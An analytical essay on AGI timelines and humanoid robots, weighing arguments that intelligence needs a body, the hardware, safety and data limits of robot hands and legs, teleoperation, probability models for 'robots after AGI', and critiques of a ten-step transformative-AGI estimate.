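Some people argue that general intelligence requires physical experience. In 1990 the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad compared a computer that handles only symbols to a person trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more words, never to the things they refer to. Rodney Brooks argued the same year that an intelligent machine has to ground its knowledge in the physical world through its own sensors and movements. If they are right, AGI would require robots, or at least a lot of physical data, and anyone who thinks good robots are 20 years away should expect AGI to take at least that long.

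Levine holds a milder view, that work with robots will improve the rest of AI. His first reason is that a video contains far more detail than a system can learn, including every cloud and passer-by, and a system with a job has a basis for deciding which details matter. Someone who knows they will have to play tennis, for example, learns more from a year of watching sport than someone who just watches. His second reason is that people use physical experience to think about abstract things, as when they say that a company has momentum. Levine admits to being "extremely biased" on this question.

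The obvious objection is that models without bodies have already advanced very far. Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like worlds without instructions, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard rules and 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said people may one day see Astra as the arrival of AGI (Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*). Models like these have even become better at using bodies. In tests by the evaluator Robocurve, Claude Fable 5 put a block in a bowl 5% of the time, while Astra did so 95% of the time.

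People who argue that intelligence needs a body can answer that these models have second-hand physical experience, because text and pictures record what billions of people have seen and done. That experience seems not to be enough for work done with the hands. In Artificial Analysis' test, all nine models steered a simulated humanoid around a warehouse perfectly, but none got any laundry into the washing machine, and in 90 attempts at loading a dishwasher they put away only five dishes.

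But most forecasters define AGI in a way that doesn't require physical tasks such as doing laundry. Supporting the strong claim would require an example of office work or research that AI keeps failing at because it has no body, and so far the clear failures are in physical tasks. Levine's milder claim could still be true. A developer could test it by training two models that differ only in whether they learn from robot data, then comparing them on work unrelated to robots.

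## The view that robot bodies will lag behind AI

An AGI that could do any office job would still need a machine to carry boxes or change a bed. Some roboticists expect that machine to be the bottleneck. Hands, touch sensors, motors and safe legs improve at the pace of mechanical engineering, so they think capable humanoids could come long after AGI, even if AGI arrives early. The industry is more hopeful. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told journalists in March 2025 that useful humanoids were a "few-years-away problem", according to Scientific American.

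Rodney Brooks made the best-known opposing forecast the same month: "Deployable dexterity will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036." He repeats it in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) and adds that walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to be near people unless someone invents new kinds of mechanical systems. Brooks has built humanoids since 1992 and has publicly scored his own predictions about technology since 2018. He concedes that dexterity "may improve markedly" by 2036. His forecast therefore allows for robots much better than today's, and it doesn't specify how dexterous a robot hand would have to be to prove it wrong.

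How much the forecast rules out depends on how much work needs good hands. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who expects robots to take a long time, and METR's Ajeya Cotra consider a world full of cheap, reliable humanoids with poor hands. Lee thinks such robots could still do most tasks, though people might have to redesign machines with bigger knobs. Brooks would answer that the point of a humanoid is to do existing jobs without redesigning anything.

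### What cameras miss

In his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*, Brooks argues that robot companies are collecting the wrong data. Figure and Tesla had announced plans to teach robots from videos of people at work. A video shows where the fingers go, but not how hard they press or when an object starts to slip. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 touch receptors, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman took seven seconds to pick a match out of a box and light it, and four times as long with her fingertips numbed.

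Brooks argues that before machine learning succeeded with speech, pictures and text, engineers had already worked out which parts of each signal matter to people. Speech recognition, for example, built on decades of telephone research into how far a voice can be compressed and still be understood. Nobody has a comparable way to record, transmit and play back touch.

The match demonstration is weaker evidence than it looks. A robotics researcher commenting on the essay pointed out that the woman had relied on touch all her life, yet needed only about 20 seconds to find a way to manage without it. With practice, she might have become nearly as fast as before. The researcher's group has built soft robot hands that handle objects robustly without any sensors.

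Robot makers have also worked on touch. Chris Paxton's *Are Humanoid Robots Ready for the Real World?*, a roboticist's blog post replying to Brooks, notes that the Figure 03 has touch sensors in its hands and that 1X's NEO can measure forces through its tendons. Cameras in the hands can also show a grasp that the head camera can't see. A robot that practises by trial and error can learn from touch readings that no human demonstrator could feel.

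These replies answer the complaint about data better than the one about hands. Brooks writes that nobody has made jointed fingers that are strong and durable enough for real industrial work. Most working robots still use suction cups or two parallel jaws, a design from the mid-1960s.

### Falls, heat and wear

Current humanoids balance with stiff limbs and powerful motors, which add energy whenever the robot starts to tip. If it still falls, its legs are already moving fast, and cutting the power doesn't stop them. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres from a full-size walking robot.

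The fact that small humanoids feel safe to stand beside is little evidence that large ones are safe. Doubling every length in a robot multiplies its mass by eight (2³), and Brooks concludes that the energy needed to steady it also rises eightfold. A fall releases sixteen times as much energy, because the larger robot's weight also drops twice as far. This energy is mass × gravity × the height of the centre of mass, so it grows with the fourth power of length.

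A robot 0.9 metres tall that weighs 9 kilograms, with its centre of mass halfway up, releases about 40 joules when it falls flat. A robot of the same proportions that is 1.8 metres tall weighs 72 kilograms and releases about 640 joules, 16 times as much.

Makers can reduce this energy by building lighter robots. A 1.8-metre robot that weighed only 30 kilograms, as NEO does, would release about 265 joules if it fell. But a light robot can't carry much or help an elderly person out of bed, which is one of the main jobs people want humanoids for. 1X, which makes NEO, still excludes families with young children from its home tests, according to Understanding AI (2026). Agility Robotics keeps its humanoids in enclosures, away from workers. A commenter who seems to speak for Agility wrote under Brooks's essay that a robot able to leave its enclosure in a factory was 24 months away, so late 2027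 should provide an early test of the safety half of his forecast.

Wheels would remove much of the danger, but robots on wheels couldn't climb stairs. Brooks expects plenty of wheeled robots within 15 years, many with simple grippers, and thinks people will still call them humanoids. His forecast is less discouraging for someone who wants help around the house and doesn't care what the robot looks like.

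Heat and wear are less dramatic problems. Unitree's G1, one of the most common humanoids, can work for 5 to 15 minutes before it needs about 10 minutes to cool, so it spends between 40% and two-thirds of its time resting. The G1 is a cheap robot, and Understanding AI leaves open whether better ones overheat as badly. Agility had robots that fell over when they crouched but worked again once they stood up. Thousands of steps had slightly bent a circuit board in the leg, so that crouching pulled a cable loose. AI might have diagnosed this fault faster, but only after the robots had walked far enough to cause it.

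One of Brooks's Sawyer robots ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, the equivalent of about 17 years of 40-hour weeks. But Sawyer had no legs, and Brooks's company sold its robots with simple grippers. The durability problem for humanoids seems to lie mainly in their legs and hands.

### Moravec's paradox

In August 2026 a robot in Beijing ran 100 metres in 8.86 seconds, faster than any person has run it. But Karol Hausman, a co-founder of Physical Intelligence, told Understanding AI that picking up a Coke can "turns out to be very, very difficult".

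Roboticists call this kind of reversal Moravec's paradox. Hans Moravec observed in the 1980s that it was fairly easy to make a computer play checkers as well as an adult, but very hard to give it the perception and movement of a one-year-old. The usual explanation is that animals have been evolving to see, balance and grasp for hundreds of millions of years, so people do these things without noticing how complicated they are. Abstract reasoning evolved recently, and feels hard because we are bad at it. Sprinting and dancing are easier for robots than they look because the floor stays still. Handling a bag of chips is harder because the bag changes shape in the hand.

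The paradox makes it easier to believe that AGI could arrive before capable humanoid robots. AI can now write code unaided for hours, yet in one test nine leading models all failed to get simulated laundry into a washing machine. But the paradox doesn't show whether robots lack good bodies or good control, since evolution shaped both the hand and the brain that moves it. It is also not a fixed law. Machines used to struggle to recognize faces and speech, which people do easily, until researchers trained large networks on enough examples.

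### The 100,000-year data gap

Robots still lack enough training data of their own, according to Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley. In *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year "Data Gap"* (2025), he estimates that a person would need about 100,000 years to read and view the data used to train a large vision-language model. The largest robot dataset he knew of, with both video and the robot's movements, covered about one year.

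The larger figure is easy to approximate. *The Stanford Emerging Technology Review 2026* (2026) reports that Meta trained a Llama model on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). At 1.3 tokens per word, that is about 11.5 trillion words. Reading that many words at 250 a minute, without stopping, would take about 88,000 years. Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, gets only 20,000 years from a similar calculation, so the estimate is rough.

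Goldberg expects data to produce general-purpose robots eventually, so his remark that one would be ready in 100,000 years at current rates is not a forecast. An MIT (2025) notice for one of his talks gives the gap as a ratio, "100,000x". How long it takes to close depends on how fast the data grows. If the total doubled every year, closing the gap would take about 17 years, and if it grew tenfold every year, it would take five. IBM's *The data gap that's holding back robotics* reports that Scale AI alone collected more than 100,000 hours (over 11 years) of robot data in less than a year.

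The ratio also depends on how one measures the data. A person reading 250 words a minute takes in about five tokens a second. A robot that records ten images a second, each encoded as a couple of hundred tokens, takes in about 2,000. Counted in raw tokens, Goldberg's gap shrinks from 100,000 times to a few hundred, which is much closer to Sergey Levine's estimate of 10 to 100. But most of the robot's tokens add almost no new information, because one second of folding a towel looks much like the next.

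Paxton's *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* allows for this by counting only one useful token per image. At ten images a second, one robot would need more than 6,000 years to collect 2 trillion tokens, the size of an older Llama model's training set. Paxton raises this to 70,000 years to allow for idle time and useless recordings, so a thousand robots would need 70 years. He divides that by ten to account for simulated data and by ten again for videos of people, which gives 0.7 years, at a cost of about $1 billion.

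The last step is too generous, because ten years of simulation and ten years of video for every year of robot data, as Paxton assumes, add up to 21 years of data, not 100. A thousand robots would then need about 3.3 years. This is still well within the decade, so the dispute is about whether simulation and video can substitute for robot data. If neither can, the robots would need 70 years.

Goldberg doubts that simulation or online video can substitute for data from real robots. Simulation works well for walking and flying, but when a robot handles objects, an error of less than a millimetre can make it drop a glass. YouTube holds about 35,000 years of video, but nobody can reliably recover precise finger movements from two-dimensional video.

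Research in 2026 has weakened the second objection, mostly with video from cameras that people wear while they work. *HumanScale* (2026) draws on a collection with a million hours of human activity, compared with about 20,000 hours in all public robot datasets. *EgoScale* (2026) trained a model for dexterous hands on 20,854 hours of such video, then on about 50 hours of closely matched human recordings and 4 hours of robot data. But *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) points out that most such video still lacks the action labels a robot needs. *Ego4WAM* (2026) concludes that human data reduces the need for robot data but does not eliminate it, and that more hours do not always help.

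Goldberg's own solution is to use traditional engineering to get robots into paid work sooner, so that they collect data on the job. Ambi Robotics, which he co-founded, gathered 22 years of data in four years from machines that sort packages, an impressive amount but limited to that task.

The data gap is a better argument against today's training methods than for a long wait between AGI and capable humanoid robots. People learn to load a dishwasher without 100,000 years of examples, so an AGI that learned physical skills as efficiently as they do would need far less robot data than current methods require. However, an AI could meet a purely cognitive definition of AGI without being able to learn that way.

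### The teleoperation argument

Ted Sanders, who works at OpenAI, argued in a 2023 debate that existing robot bodies could not do most human jobs even with human-level AGI in control. If robots lacked only intelligence, he reasoned, companies could supply it now by having people steer them. Plenty of intelligent people would do this for $1 an hour, but hardly anyone employs them to do it. The debate was about transformative AGI, meaning AI that can do nearly all human work at human cost or less. Sanders had co-written an essay that put the chance of it by 2043 below 1%.

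Other people conclude from the same machines that software lags behind hardware. A contributor to *Are robotics bottlenecked on hardware or software?*, an online discussion, points out that remotely operated robots can fold sheets, move boxes and get around cluttered rooms. When Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at an event in 2024, people were apparently steering them, and Understanding AI infers that the hardware was good enough for bartending but the software was not. On this view, remotely operated robots are rare because an operator costs as much as a worker, and the employer has to buy a robot too.

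That explains why nobody replaces a local worker with a local operator, but not why nobody hires operators at $1 an hour. Suppose a robot costs $20,000 and lasts 6,000 hours, or $3.33 an hour before repairs. Adding the operator brings this to $4.33. If the robot worked at human speed, it would be cheaper than almost any worker in a rich country. At a fifth of that speed, an hour's worth of human work costs about $22, and replacing the operator with a free AI would lower this only to about $17. Speed matters much more than the operator's pay, and remotely operated robots are slow. Paxton describes a journalist's test in which NEO took five minutes to load three items into a dishwasher.

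But the remote link could be causing much of the slowness. If the operator is 10,000 kilometres away, signals in optical fibre take about a tenth of a second to go there and back, before any video processing. That is long enough to drop a slipping glass. Operators also feel very little of what the robot touches because, as Paxton acknowledges, touch is hard to relay. They can do little with the robot's fingers beyond opening and closing them. An AGI running inside the robot would avoid the delay and could read the touch sensors directly.

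If an operator can do a job through a robot, the robot's body must be good enough for it, but a failure could be due to either the body or the link between operator and robot. A fair test would remove as many of the link's disadvantages as possible. A skilled operator with hundreds of hours of practice would sit in the next room, with the best touch feedback available, and use the robot to do ordinary chores in unfamiliar homes for weeks. The testers would count successes, speed and repairs, and ignore the operator's wages. A second person would do the same chores by hand, holding the robot's own gripper. If that person succeeded where the operator failed, the gripper would be good enough, and the fault would lie in the arm or the link.

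Companies already run simpler versions of this test. Sanctuary AI's *AI Robotics and the Case for Teleoperation* explains that the company has people steer its robots partly to find out whether a hand can grasp a glass at all, before it trains an AI to do so. A commercial test may also come soon. An opinion piece in The Robot Report urges 1X to sell remotely operated cleaning long before its robots can work alone. If 1X made money that way with NEO's present body, Sanders's argument would be much weaker. Until some company does, the argument is decent evidence that today's humanoids are too slow or unreliable for most jobs, but weak evidence about how long they will stay that way.

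### Whether AGI could design better bodies

Some limits that looked mechanical have turned out to be in the software. Paxton's main example is ALOHA, a set of cheap robot arms that people teach by demonstration. A full mobile kit with four arms costs a little over $30,000, about as much as a single research arm used to. According to Paxton's *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, the cheap arms are much less precise at repeating a movement but can do many more tasks. AI agents have also taught two-armed robots to put pins into 4-millimetre holes. Better software can evidently make up for a lot of imprecision, but it helps less with motors that overheat or robots that fall on people.

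For those problems, the hope is that AGI would design better hardware. Paul Christiano, who argued against Sanders in 2023, assumed that human-level AGI would need cheap, human-like bodies to do human-level physical work, and that only more powerful AI could do it with existing robots. He considered the question a digression, because he expected automated research and development to matter much more. Sanders's own essay gave a 60% chance that cheap, good robots would exist in large numbers by 2043 if the necessary AI did, so even he did not expect bodies to hold AGI back for 20 years.

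Cotra and Lee disagree about how much AI would help. Cotra suspects that today's humanoids are held back more by bad brains than by bad bodies. Lee accepts that a smart enough AI would probably find a solution, but thinks the solution might need technology that takes decades to develop. He points out that engineers can build an aeroplane, but not a machine that has a bird's energy efficiency and can land on a branch. A finger that heals after a cut may be similar. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI could maintain and expand itself without any people within ten years, while Lee's median forecast is 50 years. That milestone is much harder to reach than a capable humanoid.

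Cotra asks whether anyone could build a great robot hand today for $100 million. If so, the remaining work is to make it cheaper, which engineers and factories are good at even without AGI. If not, the hand requires a new invention, and its arrival date is much harder to predict. A household robot doesn't need fingers that heal if its owner can replace them cheaply.

Brooks bases his forecast on more than 60 years of slow progress in robot hands, during which people did all the designing. That record will still be a good guide to what robot hands will be like in 2036 if AGI arrives in 2035, but a much poorer one if AGI arrives in 2028 and has eight years to work on them.

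## How the robot forecast changes when AGI is assumed to come first

"Robots will come a few years after AGI" is a formula as well as a prediction. Call the date of AGI *A*, the lag *L*, and the date when capable humanoids arrive *R*. If AGI is a strict prerequisite for them, then

*R* = *A* + *L*

and *L* cannot be negative. With AGI in 2033 and a lag of four years, the robots arrive in 2037. However well robotics goes in the meantime, they can't arrive before 2033.

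A slightly longer formula allows for robot makers succeeding on their own. Call *N* the date when they would manage it without AGI, by collecting more data and improving today's models, hands and legs. Then

*R* = the earlier of *N* and *A* + *L*

If *N* is 2035, robots arrive in 2035 and the lag makes no difference. If *N* is 2050, they still arrive in 2037 because of AGI. If *N* is "never", the forecast reduces to the strict formula.

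### A worked example

Nobody knows these dates, so the formulas need probabilities. The example below uses invented probabilities for a hypothetical forecaster, and "by 2036" means by the end of that year.

| When AGI arrives | Chance | Chance of capable humanoids by 2036 in that case |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 30% | 80% |
| 2031 to 2036 | 30% | 35% |
| Later or never | 40% | *q* |

To get the overall chance of robots by 2036, multiply across each row and add the results:

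0.30 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.35 + 0.40 × *q* = 0.345 + 0.40*q*

If humanoid robots strictly require AGI, *q* is zero and the total is 34.5%. If the forecaster gives robot makers a 20% chance of succeeding by 2036 even if AGI has not arrived by then, the total is 42.5%.

If the forecaster grows more doubtful about AI and halves both AGI probabilities, to 15% each, the chance that AGI comes later or never rises to 70%. The strict total falls in the same proportion, by half, to 17.25%. In the two-route model, with *q* at 20%, the total falls by only about a quarter, to 31.25%.

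A shortcut shows why. In the example, robots arrive in 57.5% of the cases in which AGI comes by 2036 (34.5 ÷ 60). If *a* is the chance of AGI by 2036, and early and late AGI stay equally likely, the overall chance of robots is

*q* + *a* × (0.575 − *q*)

The part in brackets is the difference AGI makes. Lowering the chance of AGI by ten points lowers the robot forecast by 5.75 points when *q* is zero and by 3.75 points when *q* is 20%. If *q* were also 57.5%, changing the chance of AGI wouldn't change the robot forecast.

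| Chance of AGI by 2036 | Robots by 2036 if AGI is required | Robots by 2036 if *q* is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 9% | 26% |
| 30% | 17% | 31% |
| 60% | 35% | 43% |
| 80% | 46% | 50% |

The 15% in the first row is roughly what the Forecasting Research Institute's experts implied in spring 2026. A second route that doesn't need AGI nearly triples the chance of robots for someone who agrees with them, but adds only four percentage points for someone who is 80% sure of AGI. Whether robots need AGI therefore matters mostly to people who doubt that AGI is near, because they expect the next ten years to pass without it, which is the case *q* describes.

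*q* depends on the reason for doubting AGI. If that reason would also hurt robot makers, as a shortage of money would, *q* might fall from 20% to 10%. The total would then fall to about 24%, most of the way to the figure a proportional cut would give.

The 80% and 35% have to cover robots that arrive by either route, so estimates based only on what AGI could do leave out robots developed without it. If robot makers also have an independent 20% chance of succeeding by 2036, the chance that both routes fail is 0.655 × 0.80, or 52.4%, and the chance of robots rises from 34.5% to 47.6%. The two routes are unlikely to be fully independent, though, since they use many of the same chips and models.

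### Why five years plus five years is not ten

If the two fives in "AGI in five years, robots five years after that" are medians, the median time to robots is usually not ten years. People who make this forecast usually add the two numbers, which would seem to give robots a 50% chance by the end of 2036, counting from December 2026.

Suppose both waits follow an *exponential distribution*, which means that the chance of the wait ending in the next year is the same however long it has already lasted. A median of five years corresponds to a chance of about 13% a year. If the two waits are independent, the chance that both are over within *t* years is

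1 − 2^(−*t*/5) × (1 + 0.1386*t*)

The chance of robots within ten years is 1 − 0.25 × 2.386, or about 40%. It reaches 50% after about 12.1 years, so the median date is early 2039.

The chance that both waits are shorter than their medians is only 25% (0.5 × 0.5), but robots could arrive within ten years without this. For example, AGI could take two years and the lag seven. Cases where one short wait makes up for a long one raise the chance of robots within ten years from 25% to 40%. Multiplying the chances that each stage finishes by its median therefore gives too low a probability, and adding the medians gives too early a date.

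The median total wait is longer than ten years, the sum of the two medians, because the waits are lopsided. Each wait can be at most five years shorter than its median, but it can be thirty years longer. These long waits raise the average of each to 7.2 years. Averages can be added, so the average total is 14.4 years, and the median total lies between ten and 14.4. If both waits followed symmetrical bell curves, their medians would add up exactly.

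Real forecasts of lags can be just as lopsided, such as the Metaculus forecast for the gap between weak AGI and superintelligence. If the waits are independent, we should expect the median total wait to be longer than the sum of their medians.

### When the AGI date affects the lag

The wait for AGI and the lag between AGI and humanoid robots probably aren't independent. A chip shortage could delay AGI and then slow the robotics research that follows, so a late AGI would come with a longer lag. But if AGI came late, engineers would also have more time to improve robots beforehand, which would shorten the lag.

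The same two exponential waits show how much this matters. In the second row of the table, they move together perfectly, so an unusually long wait for AGI always comes with a correspondingly long lag. In the third, they offset each other as far as possible, so an unusually long wait for AGI comes with a short lag.

| How the waits are related | Robots within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 20 years | Median total |
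|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 15% | 40% | 76% | 12.1 years |
| Move together | 29% | 50% | 75% | 10 years |
| Offset each other | 0% | 0% | 87% | 12.1 years |

If the wait for AGI and the lag between AGI and humanoid robots rise and fall together, their medians can be added, and both very early and very late dates become more likely. If they offset each other, so that AGI after two years comes with a ten-year lag and AGI after ten years with a two-year lag, robots never arrive in under ten years. The median total wait is then the same as if the two were independent, but the chance of robots by the end of 2036 is zero instead of 40%. The two medians alone are therefore not enough to forecast when robots will arrive.

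These are extreme cases, but something close to the offsetting one could realistically happen. Suppose better hands and legs are the bottleneck and will be ready in 2038 whatever happens in AI. Robots would then arrive ten years after AGI if AGI came in 2028, and four years after if it came in 2034. Both forecasts can be written as "AGI plus a lag", but knowing the AGI date wouldn't help predict when robots will arrive.

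Forecasters who change their AGI date often ignore the robotics work that would happen before it. Someone who moves the date from 2030 to 2034 and still adds five years for robots is assuming that four more years of robotics work would save no time. That might be right if the missing piece is an idea only AGI could supply, but it is hard to believe if the missing pieces are better batteries, touch sensors or training data. In most cases, the robot date should move by less than the AGI date, even if humanoid robots must wait for AGI.

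### Ten steps to transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) is the most detailed published example in this field of multiplying conditional probabilities. Ari Allyn-Feuer worked on AI at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders also made the argument about remotely operated robots. They entered the paper in a forecasting contest run by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. To count as transformative, AGI has to match human workers on cost as well as skill. Each probability in the table assumes that the steps above it have succeeded, and the last two columns are derived from the paper's estimates.

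| Step | Probability | Running product | Final result if this step were certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% | 0.67% |
| Find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% | 1.0% |
| Get running costs below $25 an hour per human equivalent | 16% | 3.8% | 2.5% |
| Invent cheap, capable robots and build them at scale | 60% | 2.3% | 0.67% |
| Massively expand production of chips and power | 46% | 1.1% | 0.87% |
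| Avoid derailment by regulation | 70% | 0.74% | 0.57% |
| Avoid delays caused by AI itself | 90% | 0.67% | 0.44% |
| Avoid derailment by war | 70% | 0.47% | 0.57% |
| Avoid derailment by pandemics | 90% | 0.42% | 0.44% |
| Avoid derailment by severe depressions | 95% | 0.40% | 0.42% |

The probabilities multiply to 0.4%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders invite readers who think robot bodies are unnecessary to enter 100% for that step, but this raises the result only to 0.67%. Robots therefore contribute little to their pessimism, far less than the cost of running the AI does.

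Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 60% is a conditional forecast of the kind the two models need. It is the chance of good, cheap robots by 2043 *if* the first three steps succeed, which they give a 3.8% chance. On the strict assumption, the chance of such robots by 2043 would be their running product of 2.3%. If robots had even a 20% chance of arriving in the other 96% of futures, it would be about 22%. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders didn't need to estimate that chance, since robots without cheap AGI wouldn't count as transformative AGI, so their 2.3% is not an overall forecast for robots.

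They acknowledged that multiplying ten probabilities almost guarantees a small result. Even a 10% result would require the probabilities to have a geometric mean of about 79%, and theirs is about 58%. They argued that the method was still fair because they had avoided two mistakes.

The forecast may have overlooked other routes to transformative AGI. The forecasters replied that their steps were generic and didn't depend on any particular algorithm. They did assume that the AI would run on transistors made in expensive factories, which seems safe for 2043. The forecast may also have used ordinary probabilities where conditional ones were needed. The forecasters said they had imagined a world already on course for transformative AGI, which would build chip factories and power plants far faster than ours does but would also face greater risks of war and regulation. Without that assumption,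 their 46% probability for chips and power would have been much lower.

The result is also less pessimistic about AI than it sounds. Sanders noted that they gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100 and guessed, without much thought, 3% by 2053. He considered ordinary AGI far more likely by 2043 and expected it to speed up the remaining steps to transformative AGI.

### Hurdles that can make up for each other

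Paul Christiano, their most persistent critic on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that many of the ten steps depend on one another. How good a robot has to be depends on the AI that controls it, and a weak AI would need a body far better than a human's. Likewise, better algorithms reduce the number of chips the world needs. It makes little sense to give "good enough robots" or "enough chips" a probability without saying how good the AI is.

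He compared the method to adding up five random scores, each equally likely to be above or below average. The total is above average half the time. But someone who required all five to be above average would put the chance at 1 in 32.

Sanders replied that his probabilities were conditional, so he wasn't treating the five steps as independent. He also said that the forecast for chips averaged over a wide range of possible needs. Christiano answered that conditioning doesn't help if a good result at one step can make up for a bad result at another. Christiano seems right, because conditional probabilities can account for steps that tend to succeed together, but steps that substitute for each other require a model that adds up strengths and weaknesses. Averaging over the need for chips partly accounts for this substitution, though it doesn't give the robot step a fixed meaning.

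The two also disagreed about the second step, learning speed. Sanders pointed out that a computer can simulate Go perfectly and score every game automatically, whereas self-driving cars have to learn on real roads with costly supervision. Some practice has to happen in sequence, because a robot needs to see the results of its last attempt before it tries something new. Christiano guessed that a skill might take 10,000 consecutive rounds of practice, with many robots practising in parallel during each round. If a round lasts an hour, that is just over a year. His estimate is plausible for stacking shelves but not for jobs where feedback takes months, such as managing a company, one of Sanders's examples.

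### The multiple-stage fallacy

Several readers accused Allyn-Feuer and Sanders of the *multiple-stage fallacy*, a term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. The blogger jefftk (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, quotes Yudkowsky's account of it, which describes three ways that a list of stages can produce a misleadingly low number:

- People multiply ordinary probabilities instead of conditional ones. Even when they know better, they underestimate how much they would change their minds after seeing the early stages succeed.
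- They overlook alternative routes, so they treat stages as necessary when they aren't.
- They prefer middling probabilities, so anyone can drive a forecast towards zero by adding stages.

Yudkowsky's example was the forecaster Nate Silver, who had described six "stages of doom" for Donald Trump's ultimately successful campaign for the Republican nomination. A candidate with a 50% chance of surviving each of six stages has a 1.6% chance of surviving them all. But a candidate who has already survived four is obviously stronger than the forecaster thought, so the forecaster should raise the chances for the remaining two.

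*Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy* illustrates the preference for middling numbers with a claim whose correct probability is 90%, split into two dozen parts that must all be true. For the product to be 90%, the parts must average about 99.6%. A reader who gives every part 95%, thinking that is already very confident, gets 29%.

Yudkowsky also used one of jefftk's own forecasts as an example. It listed the many things that would have to go right for doctors to revive someone frozen after death. jefftk replied that his probabilities had been conditional from the start, that he saw no other route worth including, and that he had wanted the answer to be high because he would then have signed up. He conceded that it is hard to imagine the earlier stages succeeding and fully account for how surprising that would be. An early version of his list had also included so many "other" reasons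 for failure that their combined chance was 75%.

He also defends the method more broadly, saying that listing stages makes people think about what has to happen. Businesses list stages to estimate how many website visitors will buy something, and he says these estimates do pretty well. The comparison only weakly supports AGI forecasts, because a business can measure each stage on thousands of customers. jefftk himself said that two failures were too few to judge the method and asked for more examples.

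Others defend the arithmetic. The chance that several things all happen is indeed the product of their conditional probabilities, however many there are, so a wrong answer must come from unnecessary stages or bad numbers. "Multiple-stage fallacy" is an incomplete objection unless the critic says which stage is unnecessary or which number is too low.

One forum critic of the ten-step estimate argued that its 30% chance of derailment by war depended heavily on Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A world that had massively expanded chip production would depend on Taiwan much less. The reply conceded that the 30% might be too high for this reason.

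The same critic noticed that the list contained five events that could throw progress off course but none that could put it back, such as an international race to build AGI, an investment boom, or an expensive AI that makes key scientific discoveries. If each of these three has a 5% chance of bringing about transformative AGI by the deadline when it would otherwise be missed, the overall chance rises from 0.4% to about 14%. Even at 1% each, it rises to roughly 3%. The reply called it "very reasonable" to include such events.

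The asymmetry is a real flaw in the estimate, but the 14% is no more reliable than the 0.4%. The 14% holds only if each event would make up for every missing step by itself. A forecaster can also raise an estimate by listing more routes, just as listing more stages lowers it, as the title of *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. With ten such events instead of three, at 5% each, the chance would be 40%.

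Both warnings apply to the robot forecast. "First AGI, then robots" has only two stages, so it can't lower the probability as much as a ten-stage forecast can. But if robots don't need AGI, the forecast includes an optional stage as if it were necessary, which is the second mistake on Yudkowsky's list. Someone who corrects this by adding a second route should still count overlapping routes only once. Better training data, better robot models and faster learning on the job may all belong to the same route, and giving each a separate 20% chance would make robots look much more likely than they are.

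### How the ten steps look in 2026

Several of the ten probabilities look out of date after three and a half years. The 16% for running costs affects the result most, and it now seems too low. It rested partly on a comparison with the brain that assumed a synapse does about a million calculations each time it fires. Sanders said in 2023 that cutting this figure by a factor of 10 to 100 would add 10 to 20 percentage points to the 16%. That change alone would raise the final result to between 0.6% and 0.9%.

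Ajeya Cotra's earlier forecast, which also used biology as a yardstick, has already needed a correction in this direction. The forecast was for algorithms to improve by 30% a year, but they improved by 200%, according to a retrospective quoted in a comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 predictions*. Over five years, 30% a year makes algorithms less than four times as efficient, while 200% a year makes them 243 times as efficient. These figures are for the computing power needed to train an AI, but progress in training usually also reduces the computing power needed to run one.

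Chips also look more promising, so the 46% for chips and power is probably too low, even though new power plants may be harder to add. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every seven months, or more than triples each year. Some of that growth comes from better chips rather than more of them.

The evidence on learning speed is mixed. Self-driving cars, Sanders's main example of slow learning, now carry paying passengers, so slow learning was evidently good enough. But the step requires AI that learns *faster* than people, and models still learned poorly from experience in Epoch AI's tests. The 40% estimate therefore seems reasonable. The 60% for robots may be a little low now that humanoids can sometimes tidy homes they have never seen, although their hands are still poor.

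Regulation has moved in the opposite direction, and calls for a slowdown now come from inside the AI industry. The 30% chance that regulation would push transformative AGI beyond 2043 was a guess made in 2023 about a possibility that was fairly remote then but no longer is.

To illustrate how much such changes matter, suppose the first five steps get 90%, 60%, 60%, 70% and 70%, and the rest stay the same. The estimate rises fifteenfold, from 0.4% to 6%. Cutting the chance of avoiding derailment by regulation from 70% to 50% lowers it to about 4%. None of these guesses is extreme, so the 0.4% deserves very little weight, and the ten-step estimate is useful mainly as a list of things that could go wrong.

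### The Chicago Fed's scenarios

Surveys could provide better conditional forecasts than two people working alone. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), reports forecasts of the American economy from 69 economists, 52 AI professionals, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. Respondents gave an overall forecast, then one for each of three scenarios of AI progress by the end of 2030.

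The scenarios do bundle robots with other kinds of AI. Each one describes five abilities together, namely research, problem-solving, creativity, agency and robotics.

| Scenario for 2030 | Freelance programming | Household robots | Economists' average probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do about half the jobs that take a person eight hours | Load a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | 38.6% |
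| Moderate | AI can do almost all jobs of up to five days | Load one in any American home, unaided, as fast and reliably as most people | 47.4% |
| Rapid | AI beats every human freelancer | Clean up in any home in the world and fix the plumbing, better than most people | 14.0% |

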